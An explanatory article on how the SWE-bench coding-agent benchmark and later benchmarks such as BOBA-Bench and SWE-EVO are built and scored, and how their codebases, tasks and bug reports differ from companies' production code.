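# How coding-agent benchmark repositories differ from real production codebases

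## How is a code repository turned into a test for coding agents?

A coding agent is a language model with tools to read files, edit code and run commands, so it can change a program instead of only suggesting changes. AI companies and researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can grade. One of the most widely used is SWE-bench, which a group from Princeton and the University of Chicago released in 2023. Its tasks come from the history of public software projects such as Django, a toolkit for building websites. Companies also want agents to work on their own private code, which wasn't selected for being easy to grade. How far a SWE-bench score applies to private code depends a good deal on how the benchmark's makers chose their tasks.

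### From a project's history to a set of tasks

A repository is a folder that holds a program's source code and a record of changes to it. Many public projects keep their repositories on the website GitHub. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature files a written report called an issue. To address it, a programmer submits a proposed change to the code, called a pull request, which the project's maintainers review and either merge into the code or reject. Careful programmers also include tests in their pull requests. A test is a small piece of code that runs part of the program and checks the result. For example, it might enter a forbidden username into the sign-up code and check that the code rejects it. Programmers rerun old tests after each change to see whether it broke anything.

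These records already have the shape of an exam question. The issue states a problem, the repository just before the merge is the starting point, the pull request is a known answer, and its tests can mark other people's answers. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned that observation into a procedure. They began with the 100 most downloaded Python packages of August 2023, settled on 12 projects, and collected every pull request those projects had received, 93,139 in all. A pull request then had to get past a series of filters, and each one removes a particular sort of work:

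- The project had to be popular and carry a licence that permits free use. The authors expected popular projects to have better maintenance, documentation and tests. Private code drops out at this point, and so does neglected code.
- The maintainers had to have merged the pull request, so rejected and abandoned work is gone.
- The pull request had to name an issue that it resolves, with a phrase such as "fixes #24". This removes any change that nobody wrote up in public first, which probably includes a lot of tidying, upgrading and work that colleagues agreed on in conversation.
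- It had to change a file with a word like "test" in its path. Changes that came without tests drop out, whether the programmer was in a hurry or the result was hard to test automatically.
- The project, as it stood at that moment, had to install and run. The authors worked out by hand which version of Python and which supporting packages each release needed, and they discarded tasks that still failed.
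- The tests could not depend on names that the solution had invented. If a pull request adds a function and its test calls that function by name, nobody could guess the name from the issue. The authors searched for the error messages that such tests produce and dropped the tasks. This is only fair to the agent, but it also removes many changes that add something new.
- At least one test had to fail before the change and pass after it. Reorganising code without altering what it does will rarely meet this condition.

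The rules about merging, issues and test files cut 93,139 pull requests to 11,407, or 12%. The remaining checks, which require running the code, left 2,294 tasks, a fifth of those candidates. Jimenez and colleagues report that about half of a project's candidates generally failed to install or run. Overall, 2.5% of the pull requests became tasks.

The surviving 2.5% of pull requests would represent the whole well if they were a random sample, but the filters favour some of the 12 projects over others, and small changes over large ones. 5.0% of Django's pull requests survived, compared with 0.5% of those from Flask, a smaller web toolkit. As a result, Django contributed 18% of the original pull requests but 37% of the final tasks. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, argue that requiring a merged change with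 tests heavily favours small, isolated bugs. The median SWE-bench solution changes about 15 lines, usually within a single function, which is consistent with their argument.

### One task, from the report to the grade

One of the simplest tasks comes from Django, a toolkit that checks new usernames against a pattern of permitted characters. Grosse reported a flaw in that pattern in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. The pattern ended with a dollar sign, which in Python marks the end of the text but also allows one line break there, so a username with an invisible line break at the end would pass. Grosse suggested using `\Z`, a stricter end marker, and called the change trivial.

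A patch is a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The gold patch is the human-written change that a benchmark uses as its reference solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the gold patch for this task. The patch replaces the dollar sign with `\Z` on two lines of one file. One line governs usernames in plain English letters, and the other governs those in any alphabet.

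The programmer who fixed the bug also extended the tests. In Debian's archived copy of *test_validators.py* for Django 1.11, which lacks the fix, the two username tests list nine forbidden usernames between them, with faults such as apostrophes and spaces. In Debian's copy for the later Django 4.2, each test has one more forbidden username, the word "trailingnewline" followed by a line break.

Both username tests in the extended test file fail on the old code because the old pattern accepts a name it should reject. Both pass with the gold patch. Tests that fail before the fix and pass after it are called fail-to-pass tests, and they show whether an agent has solved the problem in the issue. The same file also tests Django's password rules, such as whether an eight-character minimum rejects a seven-character password. These tests are unrelated to the bug and should pass both before and after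 the fix, so they are called pass-to-pass tests. They are meant to catch an agent that fixes the username bug but breaks the password rules. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the gold patch or the new tests. Those who run the benchmark also have to keep the agent from finding the real fix, which is public. In the setup that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes, the agent works in a sealed environment with no network access, and Epoch AI deletes the project's recorded history after the issue.

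A language model only produces text, so it needs software called a scaffold to turn that text into actions. The scaffold also supplies the model's tools, context and prompts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described a typical run with a scaffold that offered two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model looked through the project's folders, wrote a short script to reproduce the bug, and ran it to confirm that the bug was real. It then edited the source code and ran the script again. It submitted its work after 12 steps, though other tasks in the same evaluation took more than 100.

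The scaffold can greatly affect a model's score. Brand and Denain note that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 23% with one scaffold and 33.2% with another on the same benchmark. A SWE-bench score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and a company that uses the same model with a different scaffold may get a different result.

The evaluation harness prepares the tasks, launches the agents and grades their patches by running tests. For each task, it restores the original repository, installs it, adds the new tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the test files that the original pull request changed. The task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. There is no partial credit, and a patch that the harness cannot apply scores zero. The resolve rate, which companies quote when they release a model, is the share of tasks resolved.

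The harness checks only the behaviour that those test files cover. It does not compare the agent's code with the gold patch. Grosse's own suggestion, for example, also changed the symbol at the start of the pattern, which the final fix left alone because changing it made no difference there. An agent that copied Grosse's version would still pass. The harness also does not check whether the code is readable or whether a maintainer would accept it.

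### The human-checked subset

Automatic filters cannot tell whether a task is fair. Some SWE-bench tasks were close to impossible because the issue was too vague or the tests checked for something it never mentioned. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI and the benchmark's creators tried to remove these tasks. Ninety-three software developers experienced in Python reviewed 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the benchmark's 2,294. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or higher on either scale.

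The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and many tasks had both problems. These and a few other problems ruled out 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540. OpenAI chose 500 of them for SWE-bench Verified, the version used for most of the scores that companies have published since. If the reviewers had checked all 2,294 tasks and rejected the same share, about 730 would have remained, less than 1% of the original pull requests.

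OpenAI acknowledged that the rule was probably overzealous, but preferred losing good tasks to keeping bad ones. That is sensible for an exam, but it changed the mix of work. The reviewers also estimated how long each task would take an experienced engineer, and they put about 22% of the original benchmark, or some 375 of the 1,699 tasks, at an hour or more. OpenAI kept as many of these long tasks as it could, but still ended up with only 45. So roughly 12% of the long tasks passed the review, compared with more than a third of the short ones. Long tasks are presumably harder to describe completely and to test fairly, so filtering for fairness also favors short tasks. By the reviewers' estimates, 91% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified should take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

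### What has happened to the scores

In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested on SWE-bench, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program picked out some files and the model wrote a patch from those without running anything, so it was not working as an agent. In August 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% of the original SWE-bench, so part of the rise between 2023 and 2024 comes from the change of benchmark. The top score on Verified had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, citing flawed tests and signs that models had seen the answers in training.

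Other companies kept reporting results, and scores kept rising. R&D World (2026) lists 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, ranks Claude Opus 5 first in the last standings of its *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), dated 1 September. Claude Opus 5 solved 485 of the 500 tasks (97.0%), including 90% of those that the reviewers had estimated would take one to four hours. The third-place model solved only four fewer tasks. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models, because it is hard to distinguish between models when scores are this close to 100%.

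Taken at face value, 97% would mean that agents can fix nearly any modest, well-described bug in a Python project. But a company reading that number is thinking of a production codebase, which is code that an organisation runs and maintains for its users, and is usually private. It may be a monorepo, a single repository that holds many of the organisation's projects and that programmers build with shared tools. It may be in a language other than Python, have few tests, or need a day's work before it will start on a new machine. Its developers also have to do the jobs that the filters removed, including poorly described ones.

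It is easier to list the properties of production code that the 12 projects and the filters leave out than to tell whether leaving them out changes what a score means. Django differs from a bank's payment system in many ways that seem important, but an agent that can find its way around Django may do just as well in a much larger program or a private one. The only way to find out whether a property matters is to measure how agents perform when that property alone changes.

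## How much larger and older are production codebases?

Jimenez and colleagues report that the average SWE-bench task uses a codebase with 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests. The largest codebase has 5,890 files and 886,000 lines.

### Files and lines

These averages are taken over tasks, so a project with more tasks counts for more. Django, for example, is counted about 850 times. If a benchmark took nine tasks from a project of 500,000 lines and one from a project of 10,000 lines, the average over tasks would be 451,000 lines, but the average over the two projects would be 255,000. The SWE-bench figure therefore describes the code that an agent usually faces in the benchmark, and may be a poor guide to the size of a popular Python project.

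Snowflake, a company that sells a cloud data platform, has published the same counts for its own monorepo: 63,000 files and 17 million lines, again without tests. That is 21 times the files and 39 times the lines of the SWE-bench average. Next to the largest SWE-bench codebase, the ratios fall to 11 and 19. Snowflake's files are also longer, at about 270 lines each against 145. Part of this may come from the languages, since Snowflake writes mostly Java and C++, which often need more lines than Python for the same job. So the ratio of 39 probably overstates how much more the code does. (Snowflake also describes the monorepo as having 43 million lines, a count that presumably includes the tests.)

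Snowflake is only one company, and it keeps nearly all its code in one repository. A company with a separate repository for each service may ask an agent to work in 20,000 lines at a time, and SWE-bench's repositories would be larger than that. The relevant number is the size of the repository the agent has to search, which can be much smaller than all the code the company owns.

Many of the newer benchmarks use much smaller codebases than SWE-bench. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on taking a Python project from one release to the next, and its codebases average 78,000 lines. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, a benchmark built from 50 projects with a median of 1,744 lines. The 61 projects in *RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) average 1,201 lines.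 The 140 projects used in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by Cuadron and Gupta (2026), have a median of 424 lines, roughly a thousandth of the SWE-bench average.

| Codebase | Source | Lines of code | Tokens, at 10 per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake's monorepo | Snowflake | 17,000,000 | 170,000,000 |
| SWE-bench, mean over tasks | Jimenez and colleagues | 438,000 | 4,380,000 |
| SWE-EVO, mean over tasks | Le and colleagues | 78,000 | 780,000 |
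| SWE-Maintain, median project | Pan and colleagues | 1,744 | 17,440 |
| RealBench, mean project | Li and colleagues | 1,201 | 12,010 |
| BOBA-Bench, median project | Cuadron and Gupta | 424 | 4,240 |

These benchmarks use smaller codebases partly because large ones are harder to set up and test. Several give an agent a long series of tasks in one codebase and rerun the tests for each task. Pan and colleagues excluded projects with more than 150,000 lines of Python to keep setup and testing manageable, a limit that would also exclude the average SWE-bench codebase.

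Unlike the other benchmarks, RealBench has models write a whole project from a design instead of changing an existing one. Li and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that the share of tests passed fell from over 40% for projects under 500 lines to under 15% for projects over 2,000 lines. This result is about how much code a model can write correctly in one go, so it is weak evidence about whether a large existing codebase is hard to work in.

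### How much of the code fits in view

A language model reads text as tokens, which are short pieces of words and symbols, and its context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once. The table assumes 10 tokens per line. If we also assume a context window of a million tokens, the average SWE-bench codebase would fill it more than four times and Snowflake's would fill it 170 times. At 7 to 15 tokens per line, the average SWE-bench codebase would fill 3 to 7 windows and Snowflake's would fill 119 to 255.

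Neither the average SWE-bench codebase nor Snowflake's fits in the one-million-token context window assumed here, so an agent has to search for the relevant files and leave most of the code unread. The difference in size may matter more if windows grow. Claude 2's window in 2023 was 100,000 tokens, a tenth of the one assumed here, and another tenfold increase would fit the average SWE-bench codebase but not Snowflake's. Snowflake's best agent solved 62 of 65 tasks at least once in three tries, so a codebase of that size doesn't put the work out of reach, but a larger codebase could still make the right place harder to find.

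In the three smallest benchmarks in the table, an agent can read all of a typical project using less than 2% of the context window. Results from these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how agents perform when they see only a fraction of the code.

### Age

SWE-bench looks much more like company code in age than in size. Brand and Denain found that half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, and that some were already 12 years old when they wrote in 2025. The projects behind those issues must be at least as old. One issue, from 2019, concerns moving Django projects from Python 2 to Python 3. Agents also work with old tools in these tasks. Python 3.9, for example, came out in 2020 and lost official support in October 2025. Companies that are slow to upgrade have the same problem, so in this respect the benchmark's old age makes it more realistic. (It also gives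 models more chances to have seen the code in training.)

The smaller benchmarks use younger code. Li and colleagues included only projects created after November 2024. Cuadron and Gupta generally start near the beginning of a project's history, after a median of 40 recorded changes. A newer benchmark is therefore not necessarily closer to the work of a team with a ten-year-old codebase.

Older code may be hard to change because of the problems that have accumulated in it, rather than its age alone. For example, if a company starts replacing its logging library but moves the team to another project after converting two-thirds of the code, both libraries remain in use, and an agent looking for an example to copy can easily pick the old one. Dead code, which no longer runs, can mislead an agent in a similar way. Two departments may follow conflicting conventions for reporting errors. A module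 may have no owner because the people who wrote it have left, so nobody can explain an odd line or judge a change to it.

Popular public projects probably have less dead code and fewer unfinished migrations, competing conventions and modules without an owner, because maintainers review what goes in. But neither Jimenez and colleagues nor Snowflake counted any of these. Researchers could do so, for example by counting the files that still use a replaced library or the modules whose authors have all left. Private code is plausibly messier, but how much messier is unknown without such counts.

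The nearest measurements compare agents' code with public code that people wrote. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, gave agents an empty folder and a specification, then three to eight successive versions of the specification in all, so that each agent had to keep extending its own program. They tracked two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they give each function a mass:

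mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through a function, so each extra "if" adds one. Erosion is the combined mass of functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the combined mass of all functions. For example, a program might have one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 2 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 10 each, so erosion is 200 out of 300, or 67%.

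Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Compared with 473 public Python repositories, the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded, and it decayed faster. Telling the agents to write cleaner code made it cleaner at the start but did not slow the decay. If companies let agents write much of their code, some of the decay that used to take years may happen in weeks. These measurements don't show whether that decay makes later changes harder.

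### Twenty requests in a row

SWE-bench resets the code after every task, so an agent never has to work on code it changed earlier. BOBA-Bench, which Cuadron and Gupta built at Amazon, keeps the agent's changes. It consists of 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from 140 public Python projects.

Each chain follows a project's history from oldest to newest. Consecutive changes were grouped until the group altered both the code and its tests, and each group became one request. The request's hidden contract consists of the group's new fail-to-pass tests and the older pass-to-pass tests. Claude Opus 4.8 was the main model used to write the descriptions, working from the new tests without seeing the developers' solution. Models from three companies then had to agree that each description gave an engineer enough information to pass the tests. Finally, the developers' own changes had to pass every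 contract in the chain. The median request changes 73 lines in three files, compared with 7 lines in one file for SWE-bench Verified.

The agent starts each request in a fresh conversation, with only the new description and the code as it stood after the previous request. The next request arrives whether or not the agent's work passed, and the agent is not told the result or that more requests will follow.

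Cuadron and Gupta score the result in two ways. Final-state scoring requires only that the code after request 20 pass every test that still applies, so an agent that breaks something at request 6 and repairs it at request 9 can still get full credit. Strict scoring requires every request to pass when the agent submits it, and no working test to break at any point. The ten agents completed an average of 51% of chains under final-state scoring and 39% under strict scoring. Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, did best with 66.7% and 55.8%. Claude Opus 4.8, from May, did worst with 39.2% and 27.5%.

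Cuadron and Gupta compare the 51% with a success rate of 95% on single requests. Much of the difference arises because the risk of failure accumulates over a chain of requests. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each request would complete 20 in a row 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time, close to the strict average of 39%. They checked this for each agent. If *h* is the risk that a so far flawless chain has its first failure at the next request, the chance of a flawless chain is (1 − *h*)²⁰. With *h* between about 3% and 6%, the formula predicts every agent's strict score to within 3 points. The risk rises along the chain, for GPT-6 Astra from 3.3% in the first five requests to 6.7% in the last five. But for most of the agents, request 20 on clean code is only a little harder than request 1.

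Agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed, and they failed more often on requests that followed an undetected mistake. Kimi K3 failed 25.0% of these requests, compared with 5.6% when it tried the same requests on the developers' correct code. The rates were 28.5% and 13.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and 21.8% and 13.1% for Claude Fable 5, whose gap is small enough to be chance.

Many of the mistakes break something that worked, usually something the agent had built itself. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators, which are wrappers that alter what a function does. It checked the project's history for older behaviour to preserve and saw that the latest change had introduced the decorators. It concluded that nobody could depend on them yet and redesigned them. However, it had made that change itself for request 8, and two of that request's tests then failed.

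The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but these mostly checked the code they had written, which didn't always do what the request asked. Submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, hardly better than the 8.6% for all submissions. An outside check helped more. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed, and allowed one repair after each failed request, average completion rose from 51% to 59%. But the repairs also raised, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which working tests broke.

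BOBA-Bench probably makes agents look worse than they would in a well-run company, because it never adds the developers' tests to the code. In normal practice, developers would add those tests with each change, and the agent could have run the tests from request 8 before redesigning the decorators. In a side experiment where agents could see the tests from earlier requests, success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points for the two models with clean data. Some failures also come from problems in the benchmark. A model reran the most doubtful cases and attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures (17%) to tests that were stricter than the description or conflicted with it. No human has yet reviewed the descriptions.

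The projects are also so small and young that the developers' 20 changes nearly double the code in the median chain. This work is closer to building a new program than to maintaining an old one. The requests depend on each other only loosely. By one count, the median chain's longest run of requests that each build on an earlier one is six.

### Messy code or broken code?

An agent could do worse on its own code for two reasons. The code might work but be hard to build on because it is repetitive or oddly organised, or it might contain bugs. The first problem calls for cleaner code and the second for better checking.

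Cuadron and Gupta tested the first explanation by comparing how well agents handled requests on agent-written and human-written code, after confirming that both passed every earlier contract. Agents did almost as well on agent-written code, with an average gap of 1 point. The comparison covers only the stages that an agent could reach with all its earlier work correct, so it probably favours easier projects.

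Pan and colleagues tested the same question on 100 sequences of three changes. They ran each later task twice with the same agent and tests, once on the developers' earlier changes and once on the agent's own. Across 1,996 such pairs, the agents' solve rate was 5.6 points lower on their own code. When all the earlier tests also had to pass, the gap grew to 14.0 points. But two-thirds of the agents' codebases were already failing earlier tests when the later task began. Where the inherited code passed those tests and had not already solved the new task, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. Both runs in a pair used the same task, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the result.

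Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) found some evidence to the contrary in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They compared four agents on tasks from four benchmarks, and the resolve rate dropped by up to 13.1% on agent-written code. The clearest warning signs were small differences in behaviour, such as changes to how the code checks inputs or handles errors. These may be bugs that the existing tests missed, in which case the studies disagree less than they seem to.

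Undetected bugs seem to be the main problem, at least over short sequences in small projects. The decay that Orlanski and colleagues measured is real, but it has not yet been found to hinder the next agent much. It would be a mistake to assume the same of a codebase like Snowflake's, because repeated code does little harm only when an agent can read the whole program. An agent that sees a small part of the code may fix one copy of a function and never learn that there are three more.

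### Longer histories

Agents also struggle on benchmarks whose tasks cover more of a project's life. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses projects with at least three years of active maintenance and more than 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Its 100 tasks span an average of 233 days and 71 recorded changes each. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent runs the tests from the later version and writes at most five requirements, which a second agent implements. Failing tests therefore guide the work, unlike in BOBA-Bench. Even so, most of the 20 models avoided breaking any working tests in less than a quarter of tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, did so in more than half.

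*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) grouped related changes from seven projects in five languages into 98 larger steps. It reports that agents scored above 80% on isolated tasks but no higher than 38% when they had to build on their own earlier work. Agents kept adding features at a steady rate, but errors accumulated faster than they could fix them. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) linked 304 issues from 54 Python projects into chains and found that performance fell by up to 70% as the chains got longer. Some drop is inevitable, because an agent with an independent 95% chance of solving each issue has only a 36% chance of solving 20 in a row. The drop therefore does not by itself show that the code is getting harder to work on.

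The extreme case is SlopCodeBench, where the agents write all the code themselves. GPT-5.5 did best, but it passed every test at only 14.8% of the 196 checkpoints, and no agent completed any of the 36 problems. An early mistake can make an agent fail every later checkpoint, because the old tests still apply. Without the old tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints, so inherited failures cost it about half of those successes. It still failed most checkpoints on the new requirements alone.

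SWE-EVO, which is sometimes grouped with these benchmarks, asks for all the changes between two releases at once, so the agent never returns to its own finished work. GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 22.9% of SWE-EVO. Codebase size can't explain the drop, because SWE-EVO's codebases have less than a fifth as many lines as the SWE-bench average. But the changes are much larger. Le and colleagues report that the average reference solution edits 611 lines in 21 files, compared with 33 lines in fewer than two files for SWE-bench.

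## Is it harder to find and complete a change in a larger codebase?

To fix a bug, a coding agent has to find the right place in the code and then make every edit the fix needs. A larger codebase could make both steps harder. But large codebases may also come with vaguer bug reports and changes that span more code, which could lower an agent's score even if size itself didn't make the work harder. The SWE-EVO results give some reason to doubt that size matters most.

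### How an agent finds the place to edit

Fault localization means finding the files and lines that must change. He and Roy (2026), in *SWE-Adept*, describe an agent that does this in five steps:

1. It picks out clues from the bug report, such as the names of files and functions. The Django report titled "UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames" gives the agent a name to look for.
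2. It searches the code for those names. If the report has no exact names, it tries parts of words and gets a ranked list of candidates.
3. It reads a short preview of each candidate, which leaves more of the context window free than opening whole files.
4. It follows dependencies, moving from a function to the functions it calls. It stays on one path until it understands the problem or decides that the path is irrelevant, and then tries the next.
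5. It decides where to edit by dropping the weak candidates, reading the others in full and ranking them.

Searches return more false matches in a larger codebase. Suppose a word from the report appears in one of every 200 files. A search for it would return 15 files in the average SWE-bench codebase and 315 in Snowflake's monorepo. An agent that opens five of them has seen a third of the matches in SWE-bench and less than 2% in Snowflake. But a search for a name that appears in only one file returns just that file in a codebase of any size, so size should hurt most when the report contains no distinctive terms.

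*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a request to stop duplicate jobs after a worker restarts. The relevant code might use names like `claim_epoch` and `lease_owner`, which share no words with the request. Searching by meaning can find that code, though it can also return code that is similar but irrelevant. Agents don't use it much. In *CodeScaleBench*, agents with access to both keyword and natural-language search made 4,813 keyword searches and only 587 natural-language ones. Jarmak built that benchmark at Sourcegraph, which sells code search.

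Long chains of dependencies also make it harder to find the code that needs changing. A wrong message on a sign-up page might come from the page itself, the form behind it, the function that checks the form, or a settings file that function reads. If each piece of code leads to three others that could hold the cause, there are 9 paths after two steps and 243 after five. He and Roy found that their agent was less accurate on tasks where it searched deepest than on those where it searched to a moderate depth, probably because it searched deepest on the hardest tasks.

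However, small codebases can also have long chains. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026) reports that agents did steadily worse as questions moved from code in one file to code across a whole repository, and some of the projects it used have only a few thousand lines. Conversely, a monorepo with a thousand unrelated services may have chains no longer than those in one of its services.

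### From word search to agents

In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues ranked files with BM25, a standard formula that scores a file by the words it shares with the bug report and gives rare words more weight, and pasted the top files into the prompt. With room for 27,000 tokens, about 40% of prompts included every file that the gold patch edits, and almost half included none of them. With 50,000 tokens, 46% included every file, but the extra code seems to have lowered the models' performance. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of tasks with 13,000 tokens and only 1.22% with 50,000.

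When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the gold patch edits, its resolve rate rose from 1.96% to 4.8%. When they also hid everything in those files except the edited lines and 15 lines on either side, the rate reached 5.9%. Claude 2 therefore lost more than half of its possible successes to poor search, but it still failed 94% of tasks when it knew almost exactly where to look, so most of the difficulty at that time was in writing the fix.

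Agents now find the right file in most SWE-bench tasks. The system in *SHERLOC* (2026) found it on the first guess in 84% of tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 fairly self-contained tasks. Functions are harder to find than files. The system in *IssueExec* (2026), running on the older GPT-4o, had a first-guess recall of 70% for files and 41% for functions on the same subset.

He and Roy compared agents on SWE-bench Lite and on 200 tasks from *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a harder benchmark. Each agent ranked the places it predicted would need editing. Its file predictions counted as correct only if the top three included every file in the gold patch, and its function predictions only if the top five included every function. The table compares their system, SWE-Adept, with SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold.

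| Scaffold and model | Benchmark | All files found | All functions found | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 84.3% | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5.2 | Pro | 71.0% | 37.8% | 30.3% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 90.5% | 78.6% | 66.0% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pro | 78.0% | 55.0% | 39.5% |
| SWE-Adept, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 92.3% | 70.8% | 58.8% |
| SWE-Adept, GPT-5.2 | Pro | 77.5% | 46.0% | 37.8% |
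| SWE-Adept, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 97.0% | 87.8% | 71.3% |
| SWE-Adept, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pro | 85.8% | 63.3% | 45.0% |

Finding and fixing both look harder on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Lite. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-Adept found all the functions in 87.8% of tasks on Lite and 63.3% on Pro, a relative drop of 28%. Dividing the resolve rate by that share gives a rough success rate for the fixing stage, which fell from 81% to 71%, a relative drop of 12%. Finding therefore seems to account for most of the drop in the resolve rate. But the scoring exaggerates its role, because it allows only five functions. If a fix edits six, the search is scored as a failure however good it was, and wide fixes are more common in Pro. The comparison also doesn't isolate codebase size, since the benchmarks differ in other ways, such as Lite being entirely Python.

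Other results suggest that writing the fix is harder than finding where it goes. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 1,319 newer tasks from 93 Python projects. The best agent edited the same set of files as the gold patch in 48% of tasks but resolved only 19%, so at least three-fifths of the patches in the right files failed. On SWE-bench Pro, Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 sort failed runs by cause. Of the failed patches that Claude Opus 4.1 submitted, GPT-5 attributed 4.9% to editing the wrong place and 50.3% to a wrong solution. However, GPT-5 saw only the last 20 turns of each run, and agents do much of their searching early, so it may have missed some failures that began with a bad search.

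The high scores on SWE-bench Lite may also overstate agents' ability. Jarmak cites Agent Retrieval Bench, by Qin and Xie, in which agents missed every relevant file in 27% to 35% of samples from 25 repositories.

### Google's bug reports contain fewer clues

Bug reports inside a company may be less helpful than those in SWE-bench. Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, compared SWE-bench with a random sample of 2,000 bug fixes from Google's main repository in the summer of 2024. They kept only bugs whose fixes a test could plausibly check, much as SWE-bench does. People had reported some of the bugs and automated tools the rest.

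Rondon and colleagues counted the words in each report that were written in `snake_case` or `CamelCase`, two common styles for names in code. Only 18% of Google's reports contained at least two such words, compared with about 60% in SWE-bench. The count is crude because it misses names that are single ordinary words and can include product names by mistake, but the gap is large. Employees writing for teammates may see no need to name the code.

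Google's fixes also touched up to twice as many files and had many more hunks, which are unbroken blocks of changed lines. The hunks were further apart too. Rondon and colleagues measured this as patch spread, the number of unchanged lines between consecutive hunks in each file, summed over all files. For example, a patch that changes lines 10, 20 and 50 of one file has three hunks and a spread of 38.

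The largest difference was in length. Almost all SWE-bench fixes changed fewer than 100 lines, compared with only about 40% of Google's. But the same paper puts the 90th percentile of bug fixes across a broad set of Google patches at 150 lines, which is hard to reconcile with about 60% of fixes being 100 lines or longer. The sample of 2,000 may be unusual, partly because a fix for a human-reported bug had to change a test file as well as the source code. If the line counts include tests, they are inflated relative to SWE-bench's, whose gold patches leave tests out. Google's fixes are probably longer than SWE-bench's, but the typical one could still be well under 100 lines.

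The same paper gives some evidence about how much the bug report matters when the codebase stays the same. Rondon and colleagues ran an agent on 78 bugs reported by people and 100 reported by automated tools. The automated reports described the error and explained how to reproduce it. Among failed runs, the agent had edited the correct file in 53.8% of those with automated reports but only 3.5% of those with human reports. All the bugs came from one repository, so its size can't explain the gap.

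Better clues are probably part of the explanation, but the bugs also differed. The machine-reported ones resembled those in SWE-bench Lite, while the human-reported ones needed larger and more scattered fixes. The agent was also weak by current standards. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, and its search tool showed at most five files at a time. On human-reported bugs, it searched three or more times in a row in 67% of failed runs, compared with 33% of successful ones, which suggests it often struggled to find the relevant code.

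### Changes across many files

Each additional file in a change adds to the risk of a mistake, much as each additional request in a chain does. Changes in SWE-bench Pro are much wider than those in SWE-bench, averaging 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Deng and colleagues excluded changes of only a few lines, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need just one or two. Resolve rates on SWE-bench Pro fell sharply as the number of files rose. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 still resolved more than 10% of the tasks that touch ten or more files, compared with 23% and 26% of all tasks, while open models resolved almost none of the widest ones. The groups with ten or more files, or with more than 500 lines, contain only 20 to 30 tasks each, so a resolve rate of 12% in one of them represents about three tasks.

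Limits on the agents may have made the decline steeper. The runs in this analysis could use at most 50 turns and $2, and GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of tasks under those limits, compared with 41.8% in the main results. Wide changes take more steps, so a tight limit probably hurts them most. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a newer test of how well agents understand a codebase, raised its limit from 250 steps to 500 for newer models to give them more room to explore.

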